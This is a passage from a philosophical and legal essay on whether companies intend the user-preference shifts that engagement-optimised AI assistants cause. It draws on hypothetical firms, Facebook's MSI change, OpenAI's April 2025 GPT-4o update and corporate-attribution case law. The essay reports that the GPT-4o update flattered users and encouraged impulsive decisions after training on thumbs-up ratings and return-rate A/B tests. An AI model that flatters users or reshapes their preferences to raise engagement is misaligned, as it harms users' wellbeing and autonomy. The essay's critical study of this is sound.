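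Studying the trial data more closely wouldn't settle this. Firm 2 might find that the people who confide also return most often, but lonely people might do both anyway. The LessWrong post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* says an A/B test (a trial of two versions on randomly chosen users) yields only one bit of information per proposed update. The post uses this to argue that such tests have probably not shaped models much so far. The same limit explains how Firm 2 can pick the winning version without knowing the reason it won.

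Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let $R(v, p)$ be the return rate under version $v$ when $p$ percent of users prefer the assistant to a friend. The A/B test gives $R(\text{old}, 10) = 40$ and $R(B, 16) = 43$. To find out what the shift contributes, the firm needs $R(B, 10)$, the return that version B would get if it left people's preferences alone. Nobody in Firm 2's trial was in that position. Firm 3's filter puts some people in it, and their return rate is 41%, so the gain divides like this:

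$$43 - 40 = \underbrace{(43 - 41)}_{\text{through the shift}} + \underbrace{(41 - 40)}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

Firm 3 could check that the filter removes only the shift by looking at users who never bring up personal matters. If those users also return less often, the filter is removing something besides the shift.

Firm 3's refusal to use the filter isn't enough to show that it wants the shift. A factory owner whose smoke dirties the washing in the next village might refuse to buy a scrubber only because scrubbers are expensive. He gains nothing from the dirty washing, and he would lose nothing if the village paid for the scrubber. Firm 3 is different because it profits from the shift itself. Even if the filter were free, using it would lose Firm 3 the 2 points of return that the shift produces.

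Firm 3 might object that it would gladly get 43% without changing anyone's preferences, but people feel that way about most of the means they use. Bratman's Terror Bomber could also gladly spare the children if the population would be terrorized anyway.

Duff's test of failure gives a clear answer when applied to the decision to leave the filter out. Firm 3 left it out to keep the 2 points. If nobody's preferences moved after the launch, return would stop at 41%, and leaving the filter out would have achieved nothing. Firm 2's launch, like Firm 1's, would still succeed if return reached 43% without the shift, and for all Firm 2 knows, that could happen. So the shift is a means for Firm 3 and a side effect for Firm 2, although it raises return equally for both.

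This assumes that Firm 3 acted on what it learned. If it left the filter out because the filter crashed on older phones, it again merely foresaw the shift. For Bratman, what the firm does later also matters. Firm 3 hasn't had to work out how to change anyone's preferences, since training did that for it. But if fewer people later confide in the assistant and return visits fall too, the engineers may have to decide how to respond. They would be treating the shift as Terror Bomber treats the deaths if they tried to get people confiding again, but not if they looked for some other way to recover the visits.

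Firm 2 could also have intended the shift, even without a test result. If its managers thought "maybe that's why they're coming back, and if so, good", they intended it indiscriminately, in Bentham's sense. This is hard to prove because few people write such thoughts down.

### Why ratification doesn't fill the gap

We can use the filter test to judge Firm 3's intentions toward people who will use version B from now on. The people in the trial had already changed by the time anyone at the firm knew. Treating the firm as having intended that change too would require a retroactive rule, such as ratification.

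The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the American Law Institute's summary of American law on people who act for others. Its § 4.01(1) defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. If a shop's buyer orders a hundred lamps without permission and the owner approves the order when she hears about it, she is bound as though she had told the buyer to place it.

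The approval has to be well informed. Deborah DeMott, who served as Reporter for the Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and approve specific conduct rather than give open-ended approval. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which a company called AC Referral had sent an unlawful text-message advertisement, and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court disagreed because AC Referral was neither the agent nor the purported agent of four of them, and the fifth didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

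Firm 3 knows everything material. Firm 2 knows about the shift but not how it affects whether users return. Whether that matters depends on whether we think Firm 2 approved causing the shift or approved winning visits by causing it. Firm 2 also keeps the income. DeMott says that keeping a benefit can be a sign of consent, but the principal may not have known the specifics or may have had a separate claim to the benefit. She discusses a client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client got $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping it. A Colorado court declined to conclude that without more facts.

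More basically, neither firm could ratify what Version B did, in the legal sense, because a program is not an agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent is a person who agrees to act for the principal, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program cannot be one.

An employee can be an agent. Suppose an engineer secretly tuned version B to talk people out of phoning their friends, and the firm found out and kept the change. The firm could then ratify the engineer's act in the ordinary way, and the intention would be the engineer's. Without such a person, the firm could at most take over an act that nobody intended when it happened, and nothing in the Restatement's definition supplies the missing intention.

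This matters little, however, because a firm that keeps a system running also acts anew every day, giving version B to people whose preferences haven't changed yet. For those people, what the firm knows and wants today is enough to establish intent, and no rule has to apply later intent to earlier conduct.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would prioritize interactions between friends and family. Facebook internally called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported what happened next in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents that they partly quote and partly summarize.

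Under the points system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or message 30. Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and that research had found passive viewing to be worse for them than contact with people they knew. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) gives much the same reason. According to the internal memos, Facebook also adopted the system because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff were afraid that people would eventually leave. In tests in August 2018, time spent went down, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. MSI was thus an engagement objective, even though it reduced watch time.

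Facebook soon received warnings about the change. Many users surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the most divisive posts were doing best. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, by its own estimate, because of the change.

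One fix the staff also proposed was to reduce "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to draw comments or shares as they travelled down a chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health information, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. She wrote in a memo that April that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Meta's *Changes to News Feed in 2021* (2021) dates the first tests to reduce political content to February 2021. That August, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

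Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* has the fullest version of the company's reply. A spokesperson said that the goal of the change was in its name, that engaging with friends and family was better for people, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The spokesperson also said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." That is surely right, but the data scientists had said in the quoted memos that the ranking rewarded anger on Facebook, not that it was the source of the world's divisions.

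If the quotations are accurate, the firm's knowledge is well established by the time Stepanov briefed Zuckerberg, if not earlier. Reliance is harder to establish. Zuckerberg's condition is much like Firm 3's decision, since he would accept the fix only if it didn't reduce engagement much. But the equivalent of $R(B, 10)$ is missing. Weakening the boost would lose comments on baby photos as well as comments on insults, and Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much of the MSI at stake came from anger. If most of it came from baby photos, Zuckerberg was closer to the factory owner, who tolerates the smoke because prevention is expensive. The condition is also reported in Stepanov's account, and it concerned a tradeoff that might not arise. Where the company did adopt the fix, for civic and health information, it clearly wasn't determined to keep the false content.

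What the documents show is mostly outrage. Publishers and parties changed what they posted, and angry posts spread further. About fourteen months after the change, Nieman Lab described data in which the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, while cautioning that such content might have risen without help from the algorithm. None of this measures whether users came to *want* angrier posts. The surveys hint that they didn't, because people who had acquired a taste for such posts would presumably have liked their feeds more. (It's only a hint, since people can get hooked on things they dislike.)

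### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says that trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In combination with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and people in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said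 that it felt slightly off. None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

These are the company's own admissions, so they are good evidence of what it concedes. OpenAI says its A/B tests look at "usage patterns", among other things, but it doesn't say what the patterns were in this case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report them in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Four employees said people who tried the update, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack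 channel to discuss its sycophancy.

The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, though both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The discussion affects the grade of fault because a team that has named the problem has identified a risk that the company can consciously disregard, whereas a tester's vague unease is a weak warning.

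OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it wants to help users thrive, and that it tracks whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the same, and adds that the company has changed how it uses feedback. This defence treats returning users as evidence of a good product, as regulars are for a restaurant. The model HH is an unusually direct counterexample, because OpenAI itself decided within days that it was worse, even though return rates had risen if the four employees are right.

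With HH, OpenAI had less evidence than Firm 2. Nobody is reported to have measured a preference shift or compared return rates with and without the flattery. OpenAI also trained HH on ratings that measured approval, so it used return rates only to choose among finished versions.

OpenAI replaced HH by going back to GG, an update from March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the sycophancy, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote after the HH episode that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. On this account, a less sycophantic GG with the same gains would have served OpenAI's purpose just as well, so by Duff's test the sycophancy was a side effect.

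The events of that autumn are more ambiguous. In August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which was less validating. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If the company then made the assistant more flattering to reach that goal, it was relying on flattery. It let customers choose a "friendly" personality, but people can want a friendly assistant without wanting a sycophantic one, and nothing reported ties the option to the goal. Altman's request in a later memo for "better use of user signals" isn't enough to support Tangermann's reading of it, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, as a decision to accept more sycophancy.

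The evidence from April is of flattery, and four days is too short to show a lasting change in what anyone wanted. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those are grave harms, but a crisis is not a preference shift, and on this evidence the wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI are still allegations. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As in Firm 2's trial, heavy use could be a cause or a result of those outcomes.

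The most suggestive evidence of a preference shift came later, when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the old model every day. Some of them may have come to need it by using it, while others may have wanted a companion all along. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many there were of each.

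### Mixed reasons, welcome changes and withdrawals

Firms rarely keep a system for a single reason. Facebook wanted people to be better off and also wanted them to stay, and Firm 3 may sincerely believe that version B is a better product. But a launch involves many decisions, and the one that matters here is the decision that left the effect in. Version B's better tax help is a reason to launch it, but not a reason to leave out the filter if the filter doesn't affect the tax help. The objection that firms have mixed reasons is much stronger when nobody has separated the effect from what the firm legitimately wants, as with GG and perhaps with Facebook's reshares. In such cases, the firm knows about the effect but doesn't intend it.

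Another objection is that plenty of preference shifts are good. A language app may leave people with a lasting wish to read Spanish novels. If the company notices that these people keep their subscriptions and builds its next version around them, it intends the shift by the means test. That's the correct result, and nothing bad follows from it, because the test determines only whether a firm intends a change, not whether the change is manipulative. Under a theory like Noggle's, that would still depend on whether the company meant its users to make a mistake. Firm 3 could get some evidence on this by describing the shift to people who have never used version B and asking whether they would want it to happen to them. Their answer wouldn't be final, but version B wouldn't have influenced it.

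Withdrawing the system is the best evidence a firm can offer that it didn't intend the effect. People don't usually abandon a means they have chosen as soon as it starts working, and HH appears to have been working, at least on return rates. OpenAI's rollback therefore supports its claim that it hadn't planned on the flattery. The support is limited because OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, and a company may drop a profitable feature to protect its reputation. Withdrawal also doesn't change what a firm intended earlier. If Firm 3 installed its filter the day after a newspaper exposé, it would still have relied on the shift until then.

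What a company does after withdrawing a system can be just as informative. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported for the Journal that OpenAI's engineers kept relying on user preferences to train updates to GPT-4o, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. A blog post of the same title by ziyunli quotes the passage. It would count heavily against OpenAI if those updates came after the rollback. But they may have included the April update itself, in which case the passage describes how the problem arose, and the warnings are evidence that some staff knew of the risk beforehand. The members of Model Behavior who disliked HH had also noticed the problem, but they didn't have the final say on the launch.

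## Can a company know or intend what no single employee does?

Firm 3 left out the filter to keep the 2 points of return that came from the preference shift. That is easy to say if Firm 3 is one woman with a laptop who ran the test, understood it and made the decision. A company of any size would probably split the work between teams. Suppose it went like this:

- The growth team chose 30-day return as the metric and set the launch rule, which is to ship whichever version scores highest.
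- The research team ran the survey and saw the share of users who would rather confide in the assistant rise from 10% to 16%. It built the filter and checked that the filter prevents the rise.
- The launch team tried version B with and without forty optional components, one of which was the filter. It saw that return was 43% without the filter and 41% with it, and followed the rule.

The researchers don't know that their filter has any drawback, the launch team doesn't know what the filter is for, and the growth team knows neither. A person who knew all of this would know what Firm 3 knows, but nobody does. We will call this company the divided firm.

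OpenAI's launch of HH may have been a little like this, since the staff who had noticed the flattery didn't make the final decision.

A company has no brain, so when a legal rule depends on what the company knew or intended, a court has to decide whose knowledge or intention counts. Lawyers handle this with rules of attribution, which treat one party's act or state of mind as another's for the purposes of a rule.

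### Looking for one guilty mind

English courts have traditionally used the identification doctrine, which attributes to a company only the thoughts of people senior enough to be its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder it had advertised at a reduced price and put out full-price packets, and the manager failed to notice. The House of Lords held that a branch manager was too junior to be part of Tesco's directing mind, so his failure was not Tesco's and the company escaped conviction.

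The divided firm's directing mind is presumably its chief executive, who sees only one line in a weekly report, showing that return is up 3 points. She knows less about the preference shift than the most junior researcher does. The doctrine works for a small business, but senior people in larger companies tend to know less about any one product. A 2023 British statute extended the rule to a wider class of senior managers for economic crimes, but one of those managers must still have committed the offence.

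American federal courts use a broader rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company answers for what any employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, the law therefore defines a company's mental states in terms of its employees'. Under this rule, a court could attribute the intent of the engineer who secretly tuned version B to the company, but the rule wouldn't reach the divided firm, where no employee has a guilty state of mind to attribute.

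### Adding up what employees know

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known attempt to treat a company as knowing what no single employee knows. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that from one branch by handing the teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports at the time.

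The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court approved this idea, called collective knowledge, reasoning that companies divide up duties and information and shouldn't be able to avoid knowing something by dividing it up.

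But the bank was guilty only if it had also acted willfully, and the judge did not let the jury find willfulness by adding together different employees' states of mind. The jury had to find either that some employee willfully failed to file or that the bank, as an organisation, had shown flagrant indifference to its duty. The appeals court thought there was enough evidence of indifference. The case allowed prosecutors to combine only what employees knew, though people often cite it as if it allowed them to construct a guilty mind from the states of mind of innocent employees.

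Later American courts have mostly refused to go further, and some have not gone as far. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, a federal appeals court looked for the required state of mind in the officials who made or approved the statements, and declined to pool what the whole staff knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, another appeals court rejected an instruction that let the jury combine what different employees knew to find that the company had the required knowledge. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a nursing-home resident died after going down the front steps in her wheelchair without a warning device she was supposed to be wearing. Several employees had made mistakes, but the highest court of Massachusetts held that prosecutors could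 not add these together to make the company reckless when no single employee had been.

Under collective knowledge, the divided firm knows that version B causes the shift, that the filter prevents it, and that the filter lowers return by 2 points. It's less clear that the firm knows the shift produces those 2 points, because that has to be inferred from the other facts and nobody has made the inference.

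Even if the firm counts as knowing this too, the courts seem right not to add up intentions in the same way. A fact is part of someone's intention only if it plays some part in why they act. The launch team dropped the filter because return was higher without it, and would have dropped a new font for the same reason. Adding the researchers' knowledge to the launch team's decision doesn't change why the team made it.

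### Groups with views of their own

Some philosophers think that companies can have intentions of their own, and that courts are wrong to look for them in individuals. Peter French (1979), in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, based this on a company's "corporate internal decision structure", which is a chart of who has authority over what and a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. One director may vote for a merger to please the chairman and another because she wants to retire. If they vote as the rules require, and the merger fits the company's established policy, the company has merged for the reasons in its policy, whatever the directors' own reasons were.

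Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more rigorous argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They show that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most or even all of its members reject. Suppose three managers at Firm 3 are deciding whether to leave out the filter. They agree that they should do so only if three things are true.

| | The shift brings in return | The extra return is worth the shift | Nothing else would bring in as much | Leave the filter out? |
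|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cara | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each manager rejects one of the three claims, so each would install the filter. But a majority accepts each claim. If Firm 3's practice is to vote on each claim and do whatever follows from the results, it will leave the filter out to keep the return that the shift brings in, an intention no manager shares.

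In this case a company intends something that no employee favours, though not quite something that no employee has *thought of*, since all three managers can read the minutes. List and Pettit's argument depends on a procedure for combining the separate judgments, which the divided firm lacks. By French's account, the divided firm has a policy of raising return and acts on it, but the policy doesn't mention the shift. Both theories therefore support the idea that the divided firm intends to raise return, but neither gives much reason to think that it intends to change whom people confide in.

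Both also describe companies as rather orderly. *Seeing the elephant* uses organisation theory to examine how people in companies behave and make decisions, then reconsiders corporate moral agency in that light. This seems sensible, because much of what a large company does is never formally voted on.

### The company as a cook

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, attributes states of mind to a company without requiring a vote. Under her model, systems intentionality, a company manifests those states of mind in its systems, policies and practices. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) uses "manifest" in two senses. A company's system of conduct reveals its intentions. The system also embodies them, because a company has no natural mind to hold them.

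Bant's usual example is a cook who follows a new cake recipe. We can see that he means to bake this sort of cake without reading his mind. As long as the steps follow the recipe, the cake is what he intended, even if a food processor beats the eggs or a helper folds in the flour. This is true even if the helper is malicious and wrongly believes that folding in the flour will ruin the cake.

Many employees in a company are like the helper. They carry out a step of a standard procedure, and their private thoughts about it aren't evidence of what the company is trying to do. Software can carry out a step in the same way. Bant doesn't consider the software an agent, because she thinks code has no autonomy in making decisions. The agent is the company, and its choices show up in the software's default settings and guiding parameters. Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* applies the same model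 to governments, which are automating more and more of their core work.

The model has several parts, and the differences between them matter for engagement objectives:

- A company always has a *general* intention to engage in the conduct that its system organises. Whether it has a *specific* intention to bring about a certain result is a separate matter, which a court has to judge objectively from the features of the system.
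- A company presumably knows the critical features of its system, meaning those it needs to know for the system to work as designed. Otherwise, the steps would have to fall into place by luck.
- If the company says the result was a mistake, it has to prove it.
- The system includes what the company leaves out and how it responds to what happens. Suppose the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes. One batch might be an accident. If he makes pancakes every week and never corrects the recipe, it is a pancake recipe.

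Firm 1 also has a system, which is to train new versions and keep the one that brings the most people back. Bant's example suggests that having this system doesn't mean the firm knows about the shift, which supplies most of the gain. A cook has to know that the recipe calls for baking powder, but not that baking powder releases carbon dioxide. Similarly, Firm 1 has to know that it is selecting versions that bring people back, but it doesn't have to know why they come back for the selection to work.

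The divided firm is in a worse position. It measured the shift, then built, tested and dropped a filter, and Bant would view all this as one system. From outside, the firm looks exactly like Firm 3. To prove it made a mistake, it would have to show that nobody told the launch team what the filter was for. It could probably do that from its emails, but the excuse would last only until the launch team found out. If the teams shared this information in March and the filter was still off in June, the firm could no longer say it had made a mistake.

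The excuse would also be weaker if someone had designed the firm so that the teams never shared what they knew. *Corporate Evil*, another of Bant's works, proposes in its abstract that gaps built into a system may be deliberate. A company that deliberately keeps its decision-makers ignorant may be willfully blind, which is a separate ground for blaming it.

### Is the algorithm part of the company's mind?

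When employees made all of a company's decisions, the law could judge the company by judging them. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, warns in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that as algorithms take over these decisions, the same approach will increasingly protect companies from liability, because fewer employees will have done anything wrong.

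Diamantis's solution, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, adapts the extended mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that anything that sufficiently assists a person's thinking is part of that person's mind, even if it's outside the skull. A man who looks up every address in his notebook knows those addresses in much the same way as someone who has memorised them. Diamantis proposes that a company's mind similarly extends to the algorithms integral to its thinking. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) builds on this idea and proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that courts and auditors could use.

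Bant cites Diamantis's work on recipes, maps and notes, but the two theories can give different answers. Suppose version B keeps a record of which users are lonely, and no employee has ever looked at it. If the record is part of the company's mind, the company may know who is lonely. Under Bant's model, the company knows this only if its system couldn't work as designed without that knowledge, or if the company shows the knowledge in some other way, such as by advertising to those users.

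Diamantis's extended-mind theory is more useful for attributing knowledge to a company than for attributing intention. If version B forecasts nothing and has no representation of what its users want, then making it part of the company's mind does not give the company an intention to change what they want. If version B does plan to make people confide in it, the theory would attribute that plan to the company, even if the plan horrified everyone who worked there.

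In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) later proposed treating an algorithm as an employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the harm as though a human employee had caused it. Version B easily meets both conditions. But under a rule that requires intent, a court would normally ask what the employee intended, which brings back the original problem that version B lacks intent.

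### Captain Cook College

Bant's model has had one major test in court, *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which the High Court of Australia decided. Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online vocational courses. The Australian government paid the fees, and each student then owed the government the fee plus 20%. The debt arose on the "census date", two weeks into a unit of study, even if the student had never logged in. The College recruited through agents, who earned a commission on every student who stayed enrolled past that date.

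*Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), a legal blog's collection of long extracts from the judgments, describes two risks the College knew about and its two safeguards. Agents might mislead or pressure people into enrolling, for instance by offering free laptops, and people might enrol who were unable or unwilling to do the course. College staff phoned each applicant without the agent present, to check that the applicant was genuine and understood the debt. The College also withdrew students who never turned up online and didn't answer repeated calls. In May 2015, half of all students were leaving before the census date, many of them because the College had withdrawn them in this way.

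By August, agents were complaining about the enrolment process and revenue was falling. On 7 September 2015, the College abolished both safeguards. Applicants now made the phone call themselves, generally with the agent present, and answered mainly yes-or-no questions. The College's monthly income from the scheme rose from $326,125 in August to about $18.9 million in December. The share of students who withdrew before the census date had dropped to 24% by October. Among those who stayed past that date, the share who completed no units rose from 81.9% to 98.9%. One support officer could reach only about a tenth of the 400 to 500 students assigned to her. The College claimed a total of more than $50 million under the scheme, according to the ACCC's *High Court dismisses Captain Cook College's appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding*.

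The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, sued under a law that forbids conduct that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable". The College argued that it hadn't intended the risks to come about, but it lost at trial, on appeal and in the High Court.

### What the judges agreed on

The main holdings reported in *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), the High Court of Australia's official summary, are that the College's system was unconscionable and that Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of its parent company, was knowingly concerned in it. The parent company was liable through him. The summary doesn't mention corporate intention, and the law didn't require intention. The trial judge had treated knowledge, intention and foreseeability as circumstances to weigh, and said that things would have been quite different if the College had been trying to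 protect students and misjudged how to do it.

Two of the seven judges discussed corporate intention at length. Justice Gordon followed Bant closely. She wrote that companies "think" and act through systems, and that systems are inherently purposive. The College had dismantled controls that it knew were protecting students, and had done so to increase its profit. She concluded that the court should infer from the design of the College's system that the College "intended this end". The end she had just named was profit, so this passage alone doesn't establish that the College intended the bad enrolments.

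Justice Edelman did take that further step. He held that a company can have intentions because of its systems even if no individual in it has them. He compared this to Australian football, where a team can score when an opponent puts the ball through the goal. (The comparison shows that rules can credit a team with something none of its players did, but a score exists only because of the rules of football, and it is less obvious that intentions work that way.)

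Justice Edelman then defined intention much as Duff and Bratman do, as a choice of ends or means. He treated even a person's belief that a result is inevitable as only evidence that the person chose it. He accepted that the College hadn't sought unsuitable students or misbehaving agents for their own sake. But its revised system made money by enrolling more unsuitable students, so he held that the College intended their enrolment as a means.

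It is uncertain how far the other judges agreed. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot rejected the College's argument about intention because the argument rested on an incomplete account of the facts. Bant thinks that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones arguably endorsed Justice Gordon's analysis, and Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, says more firmly that they supported it. If so, four of the seven judges accepted some form of systems reasoning. That is still weaker support than the law firm Sparke Helmore suggests in *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, which mentions AI chatbots and presents it as settled that a company can have intentions based on the design of its systems. Two days after the judgment, Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, told colleagues that the reasoning was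 arguably general enough to apply across civil and criminal law. She may be right, but she is hardly neutral, since she created the model, and no criminal conviction was at stake in the case.

The two judges also differ about which systems count. Justice Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of the company's senior people. Bant objects that executives could then deny knowing about a bad practice that the company's training and bonuses had encouraged for years. Justice Gordon allowed for such cases by saying that a system can develop as a practice. The difference hardly matters for the divided firm, because someone with authority set the launch rule.

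### How close is the College to Firm 3?

The College and Firm 3 each knew of a safeguard, knew that it reduced revenue because it worked, and went without it to get the money. The College didn't run a controlled test, but its figures come close to one. Of the students who passed the census date, 98.9% completed nothing, and the College would have had very little income without them. Not all of these students were unsuitable or misled, since some people always drop out, but a plan to make that much money from suitable students alone would have failed. By Duff's test, then, enrolling unsuitable students was a means to that income.

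This reasoning is weaker for misconduct by agents, which Justice Edelman treated the same way. The figures don't show how many of the new students enrolled because an agent lied to them and how many because the process was quicker. On that point, the College is more like Firm 2, which knows about an effect but not how much it contributes.

The cases also differ in that the College removed safeguards it already had, whereas Firm 3 declined to add one. Bant would treat both as choices, but removing a safeguard is better evidence of a purpose because somebody has to decide to do it and usually says why. The students' debts were plainly bad for them, while some of Firm 3's users may be better off confiding in the assistant. The College's agents were people, who could intend to mislead an applicant even if the College didn't, but Firm 3's assistant may have no intentions.

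All the College's key staff knew of both risks, so the knowledge was not divided among employees. Wills chaired the meeting at which managers reached a common understanding that the changes would go ahead, and he knew why the College wanted them. A court could have found ample guilty knowledge in Wills alone. Justice Edelman said that the regulator didn't need to show that any individual had chosen the bad enrolments as a means. But several people in this case understood the whole plan, so the decision is only weak support for finding that a company intended something when nobody in it understood the whole plan.

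### Pancakes and washing-up

A cook who makes pancakes knows that he will also end up with a sink full of dirty bowls. This happens every time, and he has never changed the recipe to prevent it, but he doesn't make pancakes in order to wash up. We therefore can't infer a person's purposes from the results of his actions alone, even when he expects those results and does nothing to prevent them.

Companies often cause effects that they foresee but don't aim for. A hospital knows that some people catch flu in its waiting room, and it keeps the waiting room because the alternatives cost too much. If keeping a system with a known defect were enough to show purpose, the hospital would be aiming to spread flu. There would then be no distinction between purpose and knowledge, or between Firm 3 and Firm 2.

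Bant can answer part of this objection because she separates general from specific intention, so a hospital can intend to run a waiting room without intending the flu. But she also puts great weight on a company's failure to correct a problem. In an article for ANZSOG, a school of government, she says her model overturns the common excuse that systemic misconduct is just administrative error. A company that has watched the same thing happen for years can't call it an accident. But failing to correct it shows only that the company knows about it and tolerates it, which is equally true of the cook and his bowls.

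Justice Edelman's definition deals with the objection better because it requires a means. If the bowls stayed clean, the pancakes would be just as good, and if nobody caught flu, the hospital would treat as many patients as before. But if the College had enrolled no unsuitable students, it would have lost most of its income. A court that applies the model this way can find that a company intended some of its known effects without having to find that it intended them all.

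This doesn't extend to the divided firm just because its system protects the shift. On Justice Edelman's own definition, a means has to be chosen, and the protection doesn't show that anyone chose the shift. Whenever someone offers the launch team a filter that stops the shift, return falls and the rule excludes the filter. The system thus keeps the shift in place as reliably as Terror Bomber follows the children to another building. But Firm 1's launch rule would do the same, and either firm's rule would protect insomnia just as reliably if that raised return. This shows that the shift contributes to the result, which the filter test had already shown.

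A company's system could still contain the choice even if no employee had it in mind. Justice Gordon lists the kinds of evidence that reveal a company's system, including internal scripts, criteria for pay and promotion, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. Suppose that the divided firm's launch form had boxes for the survey result and the filter's effect on return, with an instruction to leave out any filter that lowers return by more than 1 point. An employee could fill in the form without thinking about friends or confiding, and the firm would still have a policy of keeping the shift for the sake of return. Under Bant's model, the firm would have an intention that identification and respondeat superior would miss, and reaching that result wouldn't require treating a side effect like washing-up as an aim.

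The divided firm has no such form. On these facts, collective knowledge is about the most a court should find. That could change quickly if a researcher asked what had happened to her filter and someone on the launch team told her. If the firm then kept both the rule and version B, it would be hard to distinguish from the woman with the laptop.

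## Does refusing to find out count as knowing?

The divided firm missed the effect because nobody put its facts together, whereas Firm 4 deliberately avoided confirming it. Suppose a support manager at Firm 4 noticed users writing that they no longer called their friends. She told the head of product, who thought version B was very likely the cause. A survey due to go out the following week would have settled the matter, but he cancelled it with a one-line email, "I don't think we want this number to exist", and launched version B.

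If a test for manipulation depends on whether anyone knew about the effect, it would be strange if that email cleared Firm 4. Lawyers call what the head of product did willful blindness, which means strongly suspecting a fact and acting deliberately to avoid confirming it. For more than a century, courts have treated some people who do this as if they knew the fact.

### The driver and the deep fryer

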